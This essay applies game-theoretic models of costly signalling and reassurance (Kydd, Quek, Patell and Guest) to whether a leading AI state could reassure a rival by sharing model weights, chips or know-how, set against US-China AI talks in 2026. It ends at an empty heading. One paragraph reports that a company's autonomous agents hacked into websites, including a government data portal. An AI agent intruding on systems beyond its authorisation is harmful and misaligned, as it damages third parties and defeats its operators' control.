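# Sharing AI capability with a rival state as a costly signal of benign intent

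## What a transfer of AI capability would have to prove

In international relations, reassurance is one state's attempt to persuade another that it does not intend to attack or dominate it. States usually do this by withdrawing troops, signing arms-control treaties or allowing open inspections. A state that leads in AI (the leader) could try a more unusual method, a capability transfer, in which it voluntarily gives a rival (the recipient) some of what gives it that lead, so that the recipient can do things it could not do before. Whether this could reassure the recipient depends on what the recipient fears and why the leader's word is not enough.

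### Why the leader's word is not enough

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe. The other responds in kind, and two states that wanted only security end up in an arms race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect AI to produce an intense form of the dilemma, because some writers believe the first state to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could take over the world. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, and current tests measure its abilities poorly, so each side may misjudge how far ahead or behind it is.

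A frightened rival can race to develop AI, skimping on safety to save time, or it can attack first. Oscar Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* explains such an attack with James Fearon's 1995 account of why rational states fight. War destroys things that both sides value. If a strong state has an 80 per cent chance of beating a weak one, both do better when the weak one gives the strong one 80 per cent of the expected spoils without a fight. Such bargains fail when the two sides have private information about their own strength and reasons to misstate it, or when one side cannot commit to keeping the bargain later.

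Delaney thinks this commitment problem is especially severe for AI. A state might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. It could then break any earlier treaty, and no outside power could punish it. A rival that sees this coming has a reason for preventive war: it attacks now because it expects to be at the other's mercy later. On Delaney's account the rival need not object to superintelligence as such. If the leader could guarantee that it would share the gains and leave other countries alone, the rival would much prefer that to the risk of nuclear war. The difficulty is the guarantee. (One reader of the essay replied that governments would probably doubt that such an advantage is possible, and so would see no reason to strike.)

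### Types, cheap talk and costly signals

Game theorists call a player's hidden aim, which the other players must infer from behaviour, its type. A benign leader wants only security, while a hostile one would dominate its rival if it could. Both would claim to be benign, because a trusting rival neither arms nor strikes, and that helps a hostile leader at least as much as a benign one. Since the claim costs nothing and both types would make it, it is cheap talk and should not change the rival's estimate of the leader's type.

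A used-car dealer has the same difficulty, since any dealer can call a car sound. Suppose buyers will pay $1,000 extra for a car they trust, and a year's repairs cost about $200 on a sound car and $3,000 on a bad one. A dealer who knows the car is sound can offer to pay for those repairs and still gain $800. A dealer with a bad car would lose $2,000 on the same offer, so only the first dealer makes it. This outcome is called separating because the two types of dealer act differently and so reveal which type they are. Now suppose the dealer offers a full tank of fuel instead. The fuel costs the same for either car and both types can afford it, so the outcome is pooling, in which both make the same offer and the buyer learns nothing about the engine.

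How much a military concession reveals about a state's intent depends on which forces the state gives up. Suppose two countries are separated by a river, and one disbands the units that lay assault bridges. It loses little if it only wants to defend its own bank, but it can no longer carry out a plan to cross. If it scrapped coastal patrol boats of equal value instead, its neighbour would learn almost nothing about whether it had planned to cross.

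A costly signal is an action that a benign state is more willing to take than a hostile one, because the hostile state would lose more by taking it. Andrew Kydd's formal model of reassurance depends on this difference, which can be absent even when both states would lose a great deal.

Writers on AI policy do not always use the term so strictly. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published the first broad treatment of AI signals in 2023: *Decoding Intentions*, by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner. For them a signal is costly if the sender would pay in politics, reputation or money for going back on it. They describe four mechanisms:

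- Tying hands: a public commitment, such as a pledge to test models, that the sender would find it embarrassing to break.
- Sunk costs: a price the sender accepts from the start, for instance for large testing facilities.
- Instalment costs: a price that falls due later, as with continuing verification of AI systems or an accounting of the chips in data centres.
- Reducible costs: a price the sender pays up front and may recover over time, as with investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

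A capability transfer could be any of these four kinds of costly signal. A promise to share ties the leader's hands, a completed handover is a sunk cost, a continuing supply of updates spreads the cost over time, and a sale lets the leader recover some of it. But the CSET definition fits a promise better than a completed handover, because a leader that has handed over a model has nothing left to back down from. The recipient must still judge whether a hostile leader would have been reluctant to hand it over.

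### What the recipient would need to believe

Among the work that followed, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, an essay from before the American election of 2024, set out what "benign" would have to mean. He wants outsiders to have high confidence on four points. A handover of model weights helps with some of them and hurts with at least one. (Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model; whoever holds a copy can run and alter the model.)

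- *The developer will not cause a catastrophe by accident, help others cause one, or guard its work so badly that thieves could.* A handover makes this harder to believe, because it adds a second holder whose conduct and security the leader does not control.
- *Its statements about risks and safeguards are complete and accurate.* With the weights in hand, the recipient can rerun many of the tests, at least on that model.
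- *Its statements about how it uses the technology are complete and accurate.* The weights hold no record of what the leader does with its own copy.
- *It has no current plan to harm others on purpose, and any change of plan would show in time for others to act.* A costly signal could bear on the present plan. It does much less about a later change, which is Delaney's commitment problem again.

The rival would also need to know what else the leader has, because the leader could give away one model while training a better one at a secret site. Brundage argues that large organisations will always attract suspicion, even when some of their projects are demonstrably harmless, unless governments can track computing power well enough to rule out large secret projects.

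Brundage does not think the problem is hopeless. Adversaries have inspected each other's nuclear weapons facilities, and inspectors routinely visit chemical factories without exposing trade secrets. He hopes that a state that knows its rivals are taking precautions will have room to take its own. But he worries that the evidence needed to show that AI is benign may compromise security or intellectual property. A state that transfers capability accepts that loss deliberately, and the transfer's value as a signal has to come from the loss.

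### What a leader could hand over

The things a leader might transfer behave very differently once they have crossed the border.

| | Can the leader take it back? | Can the recipient copy it? | Can the recipient inspect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | No | Yes, at almost no cost, though it needs chips to run them | It can test the model at will, but the numbers do not disclose everything the model might do |
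| Training recipes (written methods for building a model) | No | Yes | It can read them at once, but only a training run of its own will confirm them |
| Training data | No | Yes | In samples; the whole is too large for anyone to read |
| Engineers' know-how | The engineers can go home, but what they taught stays | Slowly, through teaching and shared work | Mostly through results |
| Chips | Hardly, though the leader can stop replacements and support | Only with advanced factories of its own | It can measure performance; hidden circuits are hard to find |

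A hostile leading state would prefer gifts that it can cancel. The recipient can therefore learn more about the leader's aims from an irrevocable transfer than from a loan, but the leader cannot undo the transfer if the judgement behind it was wrong. Access over the internet is closer to a loan, because the leader keeps the weights and can switch the service off. Brundage notes that it is hard for a country to prove it will keep a promise of long-term cloud access.

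To be a credible signal of benign intent, a transfer has to be more than irrevocable. Weights give the recipient one model, which will become outdated, while a training recipe and people who can carry it out help the recipient build the next one. A hostile leading state might willingly share last year's weights and keep its methods secret, especially if other developers will soon publish a comparable model for anyone to download.

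Chips are the one item on the list that the United States openly sells to China, under licence and with a ceiling. But a recipient may not want what the leader is willing to share. In November 2026 the most advanced chip on offer was Nvidia's H200. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese buyers had ordered few of them while they tried to build their own supply, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

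### One handover, several readings

A leading state that shares AI capability to reassure a rival wants to show that it could have kept the capability to use against the rival but chose not to. The rival will see the transfer as restraint only if the leading state gives up something that a state seeking dominance would need to keep to itself.

The recipient may instead see the transfer as alignment against a third party. States arm countries they distrust when both fear someone else more. The recipient learns from such a gift whom the leader fears most, but little about what the leader will do once that threat is gone. With AI, the third party need not be a state. Hackers and would-be makers of bioweapons threaten both countries, and a leader could give a rival defensive tools against them without giving up any hostile plans.

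The leading state may also share out of confidence, because it is so far ahead that it loses nothing by sharing. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, made a similar point about mere talks when he said in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that President Trump's belief that the United States is ahead gives him more leeway to approve them. Sharing out of confidence might even alarm the recipient, which has to wonder what the leading state is holding back.

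A single transfer can combine all three. To tell them apart, the recipient has to examine what the leader kept, and often it can't.

### Company and state

The discussion so far has assumed that the sender is a state, but companies build and own most of the models in question. CSET warns that their motives may differ from their government's. A company that publishes its weights may want customers or prestige, and its government may have had no say. A transfer would reflect a state's aims only if the government ordered it, paid for it or at least visibly permitted it. A government can also promise what its companies do not want to deliver. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner think that matching messages from officials and company leaders add credibility, though officials who lack the context can still misread them.

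A rival may not draw the distinction, and Beijing would have some evidence for ignoring it. Bessent has described the lead of American AI laboratories as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, The Straits Times reported. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, attended both of the year's earlier meetings between Trump and Xi, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). Trump said in November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). Washington can make the same inference about Beijing, which Roytburg (2026) describes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI.

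If a rival state doesn't distinguish between a company and its government, the company's accidents can look like government policy. OpenAI has acknowledged that its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, found it unclear how Washington or Beijing would assure the other, after a similar incident between them, that no deliberate attack was under way. Transfers of AI capability raise the same problem of attribution. If an American company released the weights of its best model, Chinese officials would have to decide whether the release was a signal from the US government or a commercial decision.

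### Washington and Beijing at the end of 2026

Current conditions make it difficult to share AI capability with a rival. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says the United States keeps an advantage in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

The US and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue under their trade-consultation mechanism in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the Washington summit that followed, they announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' official texts, which nearly match. The White House placed the next exchange "by" November and the Chinese State Council "in" November. The White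 House also called AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

Expectations for that exchange were modest. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by the Chinese commentary account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), listed shared grades of risk, rules for reporting incidents and a voice for more countries. It added that the reporting channel had to be more than a verbal promise, with consequences for failing to report. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. That would pass on some know-how, but sharing it would be little loss to either a benign or a hostile leader.

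On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The agreement appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's account included no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* found no public explanation from either government of how compliance would be monitored. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details.

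*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網), gave November 27 as the confirmed date of the exchange. A search of English-language news found no report that the meeting took place, so its outcome remains unclear.

Most of this is cheap talk, or close to it. A public pledge can tie a leader's hands in the CSET sense, but only if somebody would notice a breach, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether an unwritten rule about military software had been broken. The chip limits are a real and costly action, and Beijing could take them as evidence of hostile aims. But a benign government that feared Chinese cyberattacks would tighten them too, so they do not distinguish a benign government from a hostile one either.

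A transfer of frontier weights would be a far larger step. The two governments did not include one in their announced outcomes, though a confidential offer would not appear there. VOA reported that Trump has made clear he does not want to share the American lead with China, and that the experts it consulted did not expect the two sides even to discuss technological cooperation.

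## Checking whether an offer separates benign leaders from hegemony-seeking ones

Handing over frontier weights would go far beyond anything Washington and Beijing announced in 2026, but the size of the offer alone would not make it convincing. Whether a hostile leader would have made the same offer depends on how much each type of leader would lose by sharing and how much the two states already trusted each other. Andrew Kydd's model of reassurance quantifies both.

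The central result of Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they will take more risks for cooperation than untrustworthy states will. Kydd developed the idea in a 2005 book. Brandon Yoder and Kyle Haynes later restated the game with simple payoffs so they could test it on students. The numbers below come from their 2020 paper, *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*.

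### Two rounds and two types of state

Two states play a game of two rounds. In each round, both choose simultaneously whether to cooperate, for instance by scrapping missiles, or to defect by keeping them. Each state knows whether it is benign or hostile, but knows only the probability, t, that the other is benign. Kydd calls this probability trust. After the first round, each state sees what the other did and revises its estimate. Then they choose again, usually over something more important.

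| What the state gets | Both cooperate | It defects, the other cooperates | It cooperates, the other defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign state | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Hostile state | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

Benign and hostile states lose the same amount when the other side cheats them. They differ only in how they prefer to respond to a partner who cooperates. A benign state would rather cooperate in return, while a hostile one would rather take advantage.

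The payoffs in the table apply to the second round. First-round payoffs are these values multiplied by α, the first-round stakes. If α is 0.5, the first round matters half as much as the second.

The second round is the last, so a hostile state always defects in it. A benign state that cooperates gets 2 if the other state is benign and also cooperates, and −1 if the other is hostile, for an average of 3t − 1. If it defects, it gets t. Cooperating is the better choice only when t is at least 1/2. If t is lower, two benign states will defect on each other even though both would prefer to cooperate. The first round gives them a chance to learn that they share this preference.

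### The stakes at which a hostile state gives itself away

Suppose every benign state cooperates in the first round and every hostile one defects. The first round then separates the types, so two benign states can safely cooperate in the second. This arrangement lasts only if neither type would do better by acting like the other.

A hostile state could cooperate in the first round to appear benign. If the other state is benign, it will then cooperate in the second round, and the hostile state can cheat it for a payoff of 2. The other state is benign with probability t, so appearing benign is worth 2t on average.

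The disguise costs α, whatever the other state does. Against a cooperator, the hostile state gets α in the first round when it could have had 2α. Against a defector, it gets −α when it could have had 0. So it declines to pretend when

α ≥ 2t.

The full calculation gives the same answer. A hostile state expects a payoff of 2αt if it defects at once. If it pretends to be benign, it expects t(α + 2) − (1 − t)α, which equals 2αt + 2t − α. Pretending is therefore no better than defecting at once when α is at least 2t.

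A state must offer more to prove it is benign when the other side is more likely to be benign. A hostile state can then expect to gain more by fooling the other side, so it will give up more to appear benign. At t = 2/3, the opening step has to matter a third more than the later one before a hostile state stops pretending.

### The stakes a benign state can risk

A benign state also gains 2t by showing its type, because two states that recognise each other as benign can cooperate for 2 in the second round. Its costs are different, though. If it cooperates in the first round and the other does too, it is better off by α, since it prefers cooperating to cheating. If the other defects, it is worse off by α. On average, cooperating costs it (1 − t)α − tα, which is (1 − 2t)α. It dares to cooperate when that cost is no more than 2t, so when

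α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t).

This holds for t below 1/2. Once trust reaches 1/2 the expected cost disappears, and a benign state will cooperate at any stakes.

The types separate when α lies between the two limits:

| Trust (t) | Smallest α that deters a hostile state | Largest α that a benign state will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 4 |
| 1/2 | 1 | No limit |
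| 2/3 | 1.33 | No limit |

If t = 1/3 and the opening step is as important as the later one (α = 1), a hostile state expects 0.67 from defecting and 0.33 from pretending to be benign, so it defects. A benign state expects 0.67 from cooperating and 0.33 from defecting, so it cooperates. If α falls to 0.4, the hostile state does better by pretending (0.53 against 0.27), and if α rises to 3, the benign state does better by defecting (1.00 against 0.67).

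Yoder and Haynes list the game's predictions for three levels of trust (t) and six values of α, and the two limits reproduce their list. With t at 1/3, the types separate at α = 0.8 and 1, but at 0.6 and below hostile states sometimes cooperate to deceive. With t at 1/2 they separate at α = 1 and 2, and with t at 2/3 only at α = 2. Two of these cases fall exactly on a limit. At t = 1/3 and α = 2, a benign state expects a payoff of 0.67 whether it cooperates or defects. Yoder and Haynes list both types as defecting there, but at slightly lower stakes the types would separate. At t = 1/2 and α = 1, the hostile state is indifferent, and they list this case as separation.

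No choice of stakes rules out mutual defection. If each state expects the other to defect in both rounds whatever its type, neither gains by cooperating alone. Kydd sets this case aside as unrealistic because states that trust each other enough could do better. It seems more realistic for two governments that no longer expect cooperation from each other, and an offer of the right size would not necessarily lead them to cooperate.

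### Too cheap to believe or too dangerous to send

Offensive realists, of whom John Mearsheimer is the best known, think that states with no higher authority to protect them must assume the worst about each other. Rosato, in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers always face the security dilemma and so almost always compete. On this view Kydd's signals fail because a hostile state will also make a low-risk concession and wait for a better moment to strike, while a concession dangerous enough to deter a hostile state will also deter a frightened benign one. Critics of reassurance call this the Goldilocks problem, and they doubt that the conditions are ever just right.

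Kydd replies that there is always an offer size that a benign state would accept and a hostile one would not, and that benign states can find it "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". Both types fear the same loss if the other side cheats, but only the hostile type also gives up the gain from cheating, so a benign state will always offer slightly more. This matches the arithmetic, since 2t/(1 − 2t) is larger than 2t for any t above zero and below 1/2. Yoder and Haynes think this refutes offensive realism as an account of rational states. They add that a rival model by Avidit Acharya and Kristopher Ramsay seems to support the pessimists but allows states only cheap talk, so it does not show that costly signals fail.

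Kydd is right as a matter of logic, but the gap between the two limits is 4t²/(1 − 2t), which shrinks roughly with the square of trust. At t = 0.1 the gap is only 0.05 wide, and an opening step of 0.22 would separate the types. But a hostile state would take the same step if t were 0.12, and a benign state would find it too risky if t were 0.08. The two governments would need to agree almost to the percentage point on how likely each is to be benign, and on what the concession is worth.

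No government can measure either that finely, least of all for an AI model. The offensive realists' objection therefore remains a reason to doubt that reassurance would work in practice. That doubt is strongest between rivals with very little trust, which is where a leader would most want to try reassurance. Yoder and Haynes's laboratory results support it, since their subjects cooperated much less than the game predicts, especially when trust was low.

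In both limits, t is the sender's trust in the other side, because the sender's possible gain from posing as benign and its risk of being cheated both depend on that trust. In Kydd's basic game, the two states trust each other equally and both know it, but a recipient weighing a real offer would have to guess how much the leader trusts it. A hostile leader that thinks the recipient is also hostile has little to gain from posing as benign, so it would be unlikely to make even a modest gift.

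### What the stakes mean for a transfer of AI

For a capability transfer, α is the size of what the leader gives up now relative to what the two states expect to decide later. That later decision might be whether the leader uses a far more powerful system to impose its will, or whether the recipient starts a preventive war to stop it. The model's price is a poor guide to α, because expensive weights that will soon be outdated may have a tiny α, while a few pages describing a training method may have a large one.

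The other quantity to estimate is how much more a hegemony-seeking leader loses by sharing than a benign leader does. For example, the shared model might find software flaws far better than anything the recipient has. A leader that plans to shut down the recipient's power grid or military networks needs the recipient's engineers not to know about the flaws it would exploit. If it shares the model, they can find and fix many of those flaws, which makes the plan much less valuable. A benign leader doesn't bear this loss, but the recipient could use the model to look for flaws in either leader's networks.

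Charles Glaser, like Kydd, expects benign states to reveal themselves by limiting their power to attack. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, credits the two of them with four ways of doing so:

- cutting forces without waiting for the other side
- passing up chances to expand cheaply
- signing arms-control agreements
- doing without offensive weapons even where they are the most efficient choice

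All four reduce what the sender can do to others. A capability transfer limits offence much less directly, because it leaves the sender's forces unchanged and adds to the recipient's. It reassures the recipient only if the new capability blocks something the sender could otherwise have done to it. A model that speeds up drug research may not do that, however valuable it is.

The leader could share only what helps the recipient defend itself, but the value of this as a signal may depend on the balance between offence and defence. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only if offensive and defensive weapons are distinguishable and neither kind has the advantage. An advantage for defence makes signalling harder because hostile states then buy defensive weapons too. Buying them therefore proves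 little, and a benign state has to make very large concessions to stand out. Montgomery illustrates the problem with the naval race between Britain and Germany, Nikita Khrushchev's troop cuts and Mikhail Gorbachev's arms policies.

A model that finds software flaws fails the first of Montgomery's conditions, because the same discovery can be used to repair a flaw or to exploit it. The leader might instead keep the model and send a list of flaws with their repairs. That would be closer to pure defence, but the recipient could not tell what was missing from the list. A hostile leader would leave off the flaws it meant to use, so the list is easier than the model to offer as a false signal of benign intent.

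### A transfer is one-sided and permanent

In Kydd's game, both states move at once and run the same risk, whereas in a one-sided transfer only the leader acts. Theorists treat the order of moves as important. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025), for example, analyse the simultaneous and sequential security dilemmas separately in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*.

A benign state was more willing than a hostile one to cooperate in the first round because the other state might cooperate too, and the benign state valued that more. But if the recipient does nothing in the first round, both types of leader get −α from sharing and 0 from not sharing. The hostile leader also has at least as much to gain from the recipient's trust, since it can get 2 by cheating a trusting recipient, while a benign leader can get at most 2 by cooperating. With these payoffs, a hostile leader would make any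 gift that a benign leader would make, so changing the size of the gift does not help the recipient tell them apart.

The leader can mend this in two ways. It can ask the recipient to do something comparable at the same time, such as opening its own laboratories to inspectors, which brings back the exchange that Kydd had in mind. Or it can choose a gift that hurts a hostile leader more than a benign one. Call the ordinary security cost of sharing c, the extra loss to a leader that had planned to use the capability against the recipient d, and the value of the recipient's trust g. The offer separates the types when

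c ≤ g ≤ c + d.

Put invented numbers on the flaw-finding model. If c is 3, d is 4 and g is 5, a benign leader pays 3 to gain 5 and a hostile one would have to pay 7, so only the benign leader shares. For last year's model, c and d might both be 1. The hostile leader then pays 2 to gain 5 and shares gladly. (If the recipient's trust is worth more to a hostile leader than to a benign one, d has to cover that difference as well.)

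Even a gift that passes this test may not bring cooperation. In Kydd's game both states learn about each other, but the leader learns very little about the recipient from a one-sided transfer. Suppose the leader still thinks the recipient is more likely hostile than benign, so its trust is below 1/2. On Kydd's payoffs, it should then defect in the second round, even though it is benign and has proved it. A recipient that understands this will expect the leader to defect and will defect too.

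The permanence of a transfer also changes the numbers. In Kydd's game, a state that loses the first round begins the second no weaker than before, but a leader that has armed a hostile recipient stays worse off because it can't recall the weights. If we add a lasting loss of 0.5 to the two-sided game with t at 1/3, for a state of either type that cooperated with a hostile one, the separating range falls from 0.67–2 to 0.33–1. A smaller step is then enough to deter a hostile state, but the most that a benign state will risk also halves.

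### Questions to ask of an offer

The recipient's analysts could put these questions to an offer, and the leader could ask them before making it.

1. **What could the leader have done to the recipient with this capability if nobody else had it?** If the answer is "nothing much", d is close to zero and a hostile leader would share too.
2. **Does the transfer take that option away?** A leader that keeps a better model of the same kind may have given up very little.
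3. **How badly does the leader need the recipient's trust?** If the recipient is about to attack, even a hostile leader would pay a great deal to calm it, so an offer made in a crisis has to cost more to prove anything.
4. **Does the leader come out behind?** Yoder points out that an arms-control agreement is a credible signal only if it favours the receiver, because a hostile state would happily sign one that improved its own position.
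5. **Would a cautious benign government dare to make the offer?** If not, such offers will be rare. One that does arrive is strong evidence, provided the gift is what it appears to be, because a hostile government would have been still less willing.

The American sale of H200 chips to China does badly on this list because the seller earns money and can keep better chips for itself. A United States seeking hegemony could sell H200s on the same terms. Beijing therefore has little reason to treat the sale as reassurance, though that does not make the sale hostile.

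A leader can use the third question to decide when to make an offer. When the leader does not urgently need trust, a smaller concession can win it credibly, because a hostile leader would give up less to be trusted. Governments tend to think of reassurance after a crisis has begun, when they need trust more urgently and a credible offer has to be larger.

### Why honest states pay more to reassure than to threaten

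States find it easier to convince rivals that they will fight than that they won't. Yoder compares reassurance with coercive bargaining, in which two states dispute something, such as territory, and each wants to appear determined to get it. A state that wants to reassure a rival has reason to hide their conflicts, while a state that is bargaining has reason to exaggerate them.

A government that publicly vows to defend an island, and means it, doesn't risk having to face voters after backing down, because it won't back down. A bluffing government does run that risk, so determined governments can make the strongest vows more safely, and a half-hearted vow suggests weak resolve.

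Few signals that could reassure a rival carry little risk for a benign state. A benign state that cuts its forces exposes itself to the receiver and to third parties. A benign leader that shares a model runs both risks, and a further one if the model leaks. A public promise of restraint is not an easy substitute. Yoder argues that hawkish voters are unlikely to punish a government for going back on a concession to an adversary, so the promise may bind it very little.

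This reluctance helps hostile states. If benign leaders are too frightened to share anything except outdated models, a hostile leader can make the same offer without giving up much, and the recipient can't tell which leader is sincere.

Yoder also raises a problem that Kydd's game leaves out by treating a state as benign or hostile on every issue. Real states agree on some issues and clash on others, and it can be hard to tell which issue motivates an action. China might want control of the South China Sea for natural resources, regional military power, control of shipping or national identity. The United States would worry much more about shipping and military power than about the other two. A state that wants to reassure another will attribute its unfriendly acts to whatever the other cares about least, as Nazi Germany did when it explained its early expansion as the reunion of ethnic Germans.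 In bargaining, by contrast, a state does better to be honest about its priorities, because that is how it gets concessions on the things it wants most.

The same doubt applies to a gift of AI. A leader might share models for medicine or weather forecasting because it wants the recipient to prosper, and still intend to dominate it militarily. The gift would be evidence that the leader wants the recipient to prosper, but not that it has given up on military dominance. To reassure a recipient that fears cyberattack, the leader has to share a capability that matters for cyberattack, and those capabilities are also the most dangerous to share.

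All of this makes reassurance harder but, as Yoder notes, not impossible. Reassurance also requires a recipient that can protect itself in ways that hurt the sender, because otherwise the sender has no reason to make sacrifices to win its trust. In an AI race, the recipient could speed up its own programme or strike first. A leader that feared neither would probably not make an offer.

A leader that wants to reassure a rival might start with domestic policy. According to Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*, the political scientist Roseanne McManus and her coauthors argue that domestic policy is often more useful than arms cuts for building trust between rivals. It can reveal a state's intentions abroad without giving an untrustworthy rival a chance to take advantage. An AI leader might, for example, pass a law that lets courts supervise how its own security agencies use the technology.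 How much the leader loses by passing such a law depends very little on what the rival does next, whereas its loss from transferring a model depends on that almost entirely. But the law would be weaker evidence of benign intent, since a government can respect its own citizens' rights and still mean to dominate another country.

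## When the leader expects overwhelming power later

A law, a promise or a gift reassures the recipient only if it will still restrain the leader after AI has made the leader much stronger. Kydd's game omits this problem because neither state gains power between the two rounds. Patell and Guest (2026) make it the focus of a different game in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival.

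They start with the hardest case, in which both sides know that the leader will get such an advantage, but only the leader knows how it wants to use it. Their "restrained" and "aggressive" types correspond to benign and hostile leaders.

### The game

The leader first chooses a signal of restraint. The recipient sees it and either waits or starts a preventive war, which costs each side c. This c is separate from the security cost of sharing. If the recipient waits, the leader gains its advantage and decides whether to dominate the recipient. Domination is worth V to a hostile leader and nothing to a benign one. If the leader holds back, both sides get 0.

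Suppose that c is 3, V is 10 and the recipient would lose 30 if the leader dominated it. The recipient then prefers war when it puts the chance of domination above 10 per cent, since 10 per cent of 30 is 3. A signal can prevent war only if it brings the recipient's estimate below 10 per cent.

### Which costs can restrain a hostile leader

The four kinds of cost that CSET applied to AI come from Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020). Fearon had described two of them, sunk costs and tied hands, in 1997. Quek noticed that these two differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. Combining the two distinctions gives four kinds.

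| Kind of cost | When does the leader pay? | Does keeping its word save the leader the cost? | Possible example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | Building a testing centre for foreign inspectors |
| Instalment | Later | No | Running the centre for years |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it never pays | A public promise that would be embarrassing to break |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, it recovers what it paid | Chips left with another country as a deposit |

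Sunk costs fail as a signal of benign intent in Patell and Guest's game. A benign leader gains only 3 by avoiding war, so it will give up at most 3. A hostile leader gains the same 3 plus a chance to dominate that is worth 10, so it will give up as much as 13. It will therefore copy any sacrifice that a benign leader would make. Requiring a larger sacrifice, such as 8, doesn't help, because a benign leader would rather fight than make it, while a hostile one would still make it.

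Sunk costs work better for threats than for reassurance. A state that cares little about a disputed territory gains little from an expensive bluff, so mobilising troops can show that a state is serious. But when a state tries to reassure a rival before gaining overwhelming power, a state that is lying about its intentions has the most to gain from being believed.

Instalment costs fail for the same reason, since the leader must bear them whether or not it dominates the recipient. Quek adds that a sender may be able to stop incurring them. For example, a leader that had promised ten years of model updates could end them as soon as it no longer needed the recipient's trust.

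Tied hands can work because the leader pays the penalty, m, only if it breaks its word. A hostile leader gets 10 − m from domination and 0 from holding back, so it holds back if m is at least 10. A benign leader accepts the same penalty because it never expects to pay it. In general, both types hold back only if

m ≥ V.

In this pooling outcome, hostile and benign leaders act alike, so the recipient learns nothing about which type it faces. But the recipient has no reason to attack, because the penalty means that even a hostile leader would lose by dominating it.

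Reducible costs have the same threshold. The leader incurs m at the start and recovers it if it holds back, so a hostile leader holds back when m is at least V. In Quek's experiments, reducible costs were the only kind that made a signal more credible even when they were low. But his theory deals mainly with threats, so the result may not carry over to reassurance.

Separation returns only under special conditions. A hostile leader might fear that if it leaves its advantage unused, the recipient will catch up and threaten it. Call that cost r. With tied hands, the types separate if

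V ≤ m − c and c ≤ r.

With the same numbers, the penalty must be at least 13 and r at least 3. A hostile leader then prefers an early war to making a promise that it would have to either keep or incur the penalty for breaking. So it refuses to promise, which reveals that it is hostile. Reducible costs can separate the types in a similar way, but sunk and instalment costs still can't.

### Penalties that shrink and aims that change

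A penalty of 10 must still be worth 10 when the leader decides whether to dominate, which may be years after the promise. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. If AI makes the leader many times richer, a fine that would hurt today may be trivial by then. The leader's reputation may also matter less, because other states will have fewer ways to punish it. Patell and Guest think the leader would still lose something by breaking its promise, since a country might prefer prospering peacefully to ruling as a tyrant, but that this loss would probably be too small to make a promise credible.

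Power shifts also make past behaviour less informative. Yoder argues that a rising state may cooperate only because others can still constrain it, so its conduct now is weak evidence of what it will do once they can't. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro find a similar problem in coercion, where greater power makes threats more credible and assurances less so. They conclude that powerful states need a reputation for restraint. The United States has some evidence of restraint, since it did not use its temporary nuclear monopoly to conquer the world. That should reassure a rival only if later American governments share the aims of the one that held back.

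Patell and Guest's second difficulty, the type shift problem, is that the leading state's intentions may change. Elections replace political leaders, and one who had no wish to dominate anyone may be tempted once it becomes easy. Suppose a benign leading state turns hostile with probability p before it gains its advantage. The recipient will wait rather than go to war only if p is no more than c divided by the recipient's loss from domination. If c is 3 and the loss is 30, the limit is 10 per cent, so even perfect proof of the leading state's current intentions would not prevent war if the recipient saw a 15 per cent chance that they would change.

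Patell and Guest apply this limit to tied hands, where it seems too strict. A penalty of 10 that deters a hostile leader also deters one who has recently become hostile. The penalty fails only if the new government values domination at more than 10, say at 20.

The penalty could come from domestic politics. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more say over first strikes, so that a president who ignored Congress would suffer more politically. The wording would matter because an AI-enabled attack might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. A 2014 bill on war powers would have missed such an attack, since it covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week.

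### Chips held by someone else

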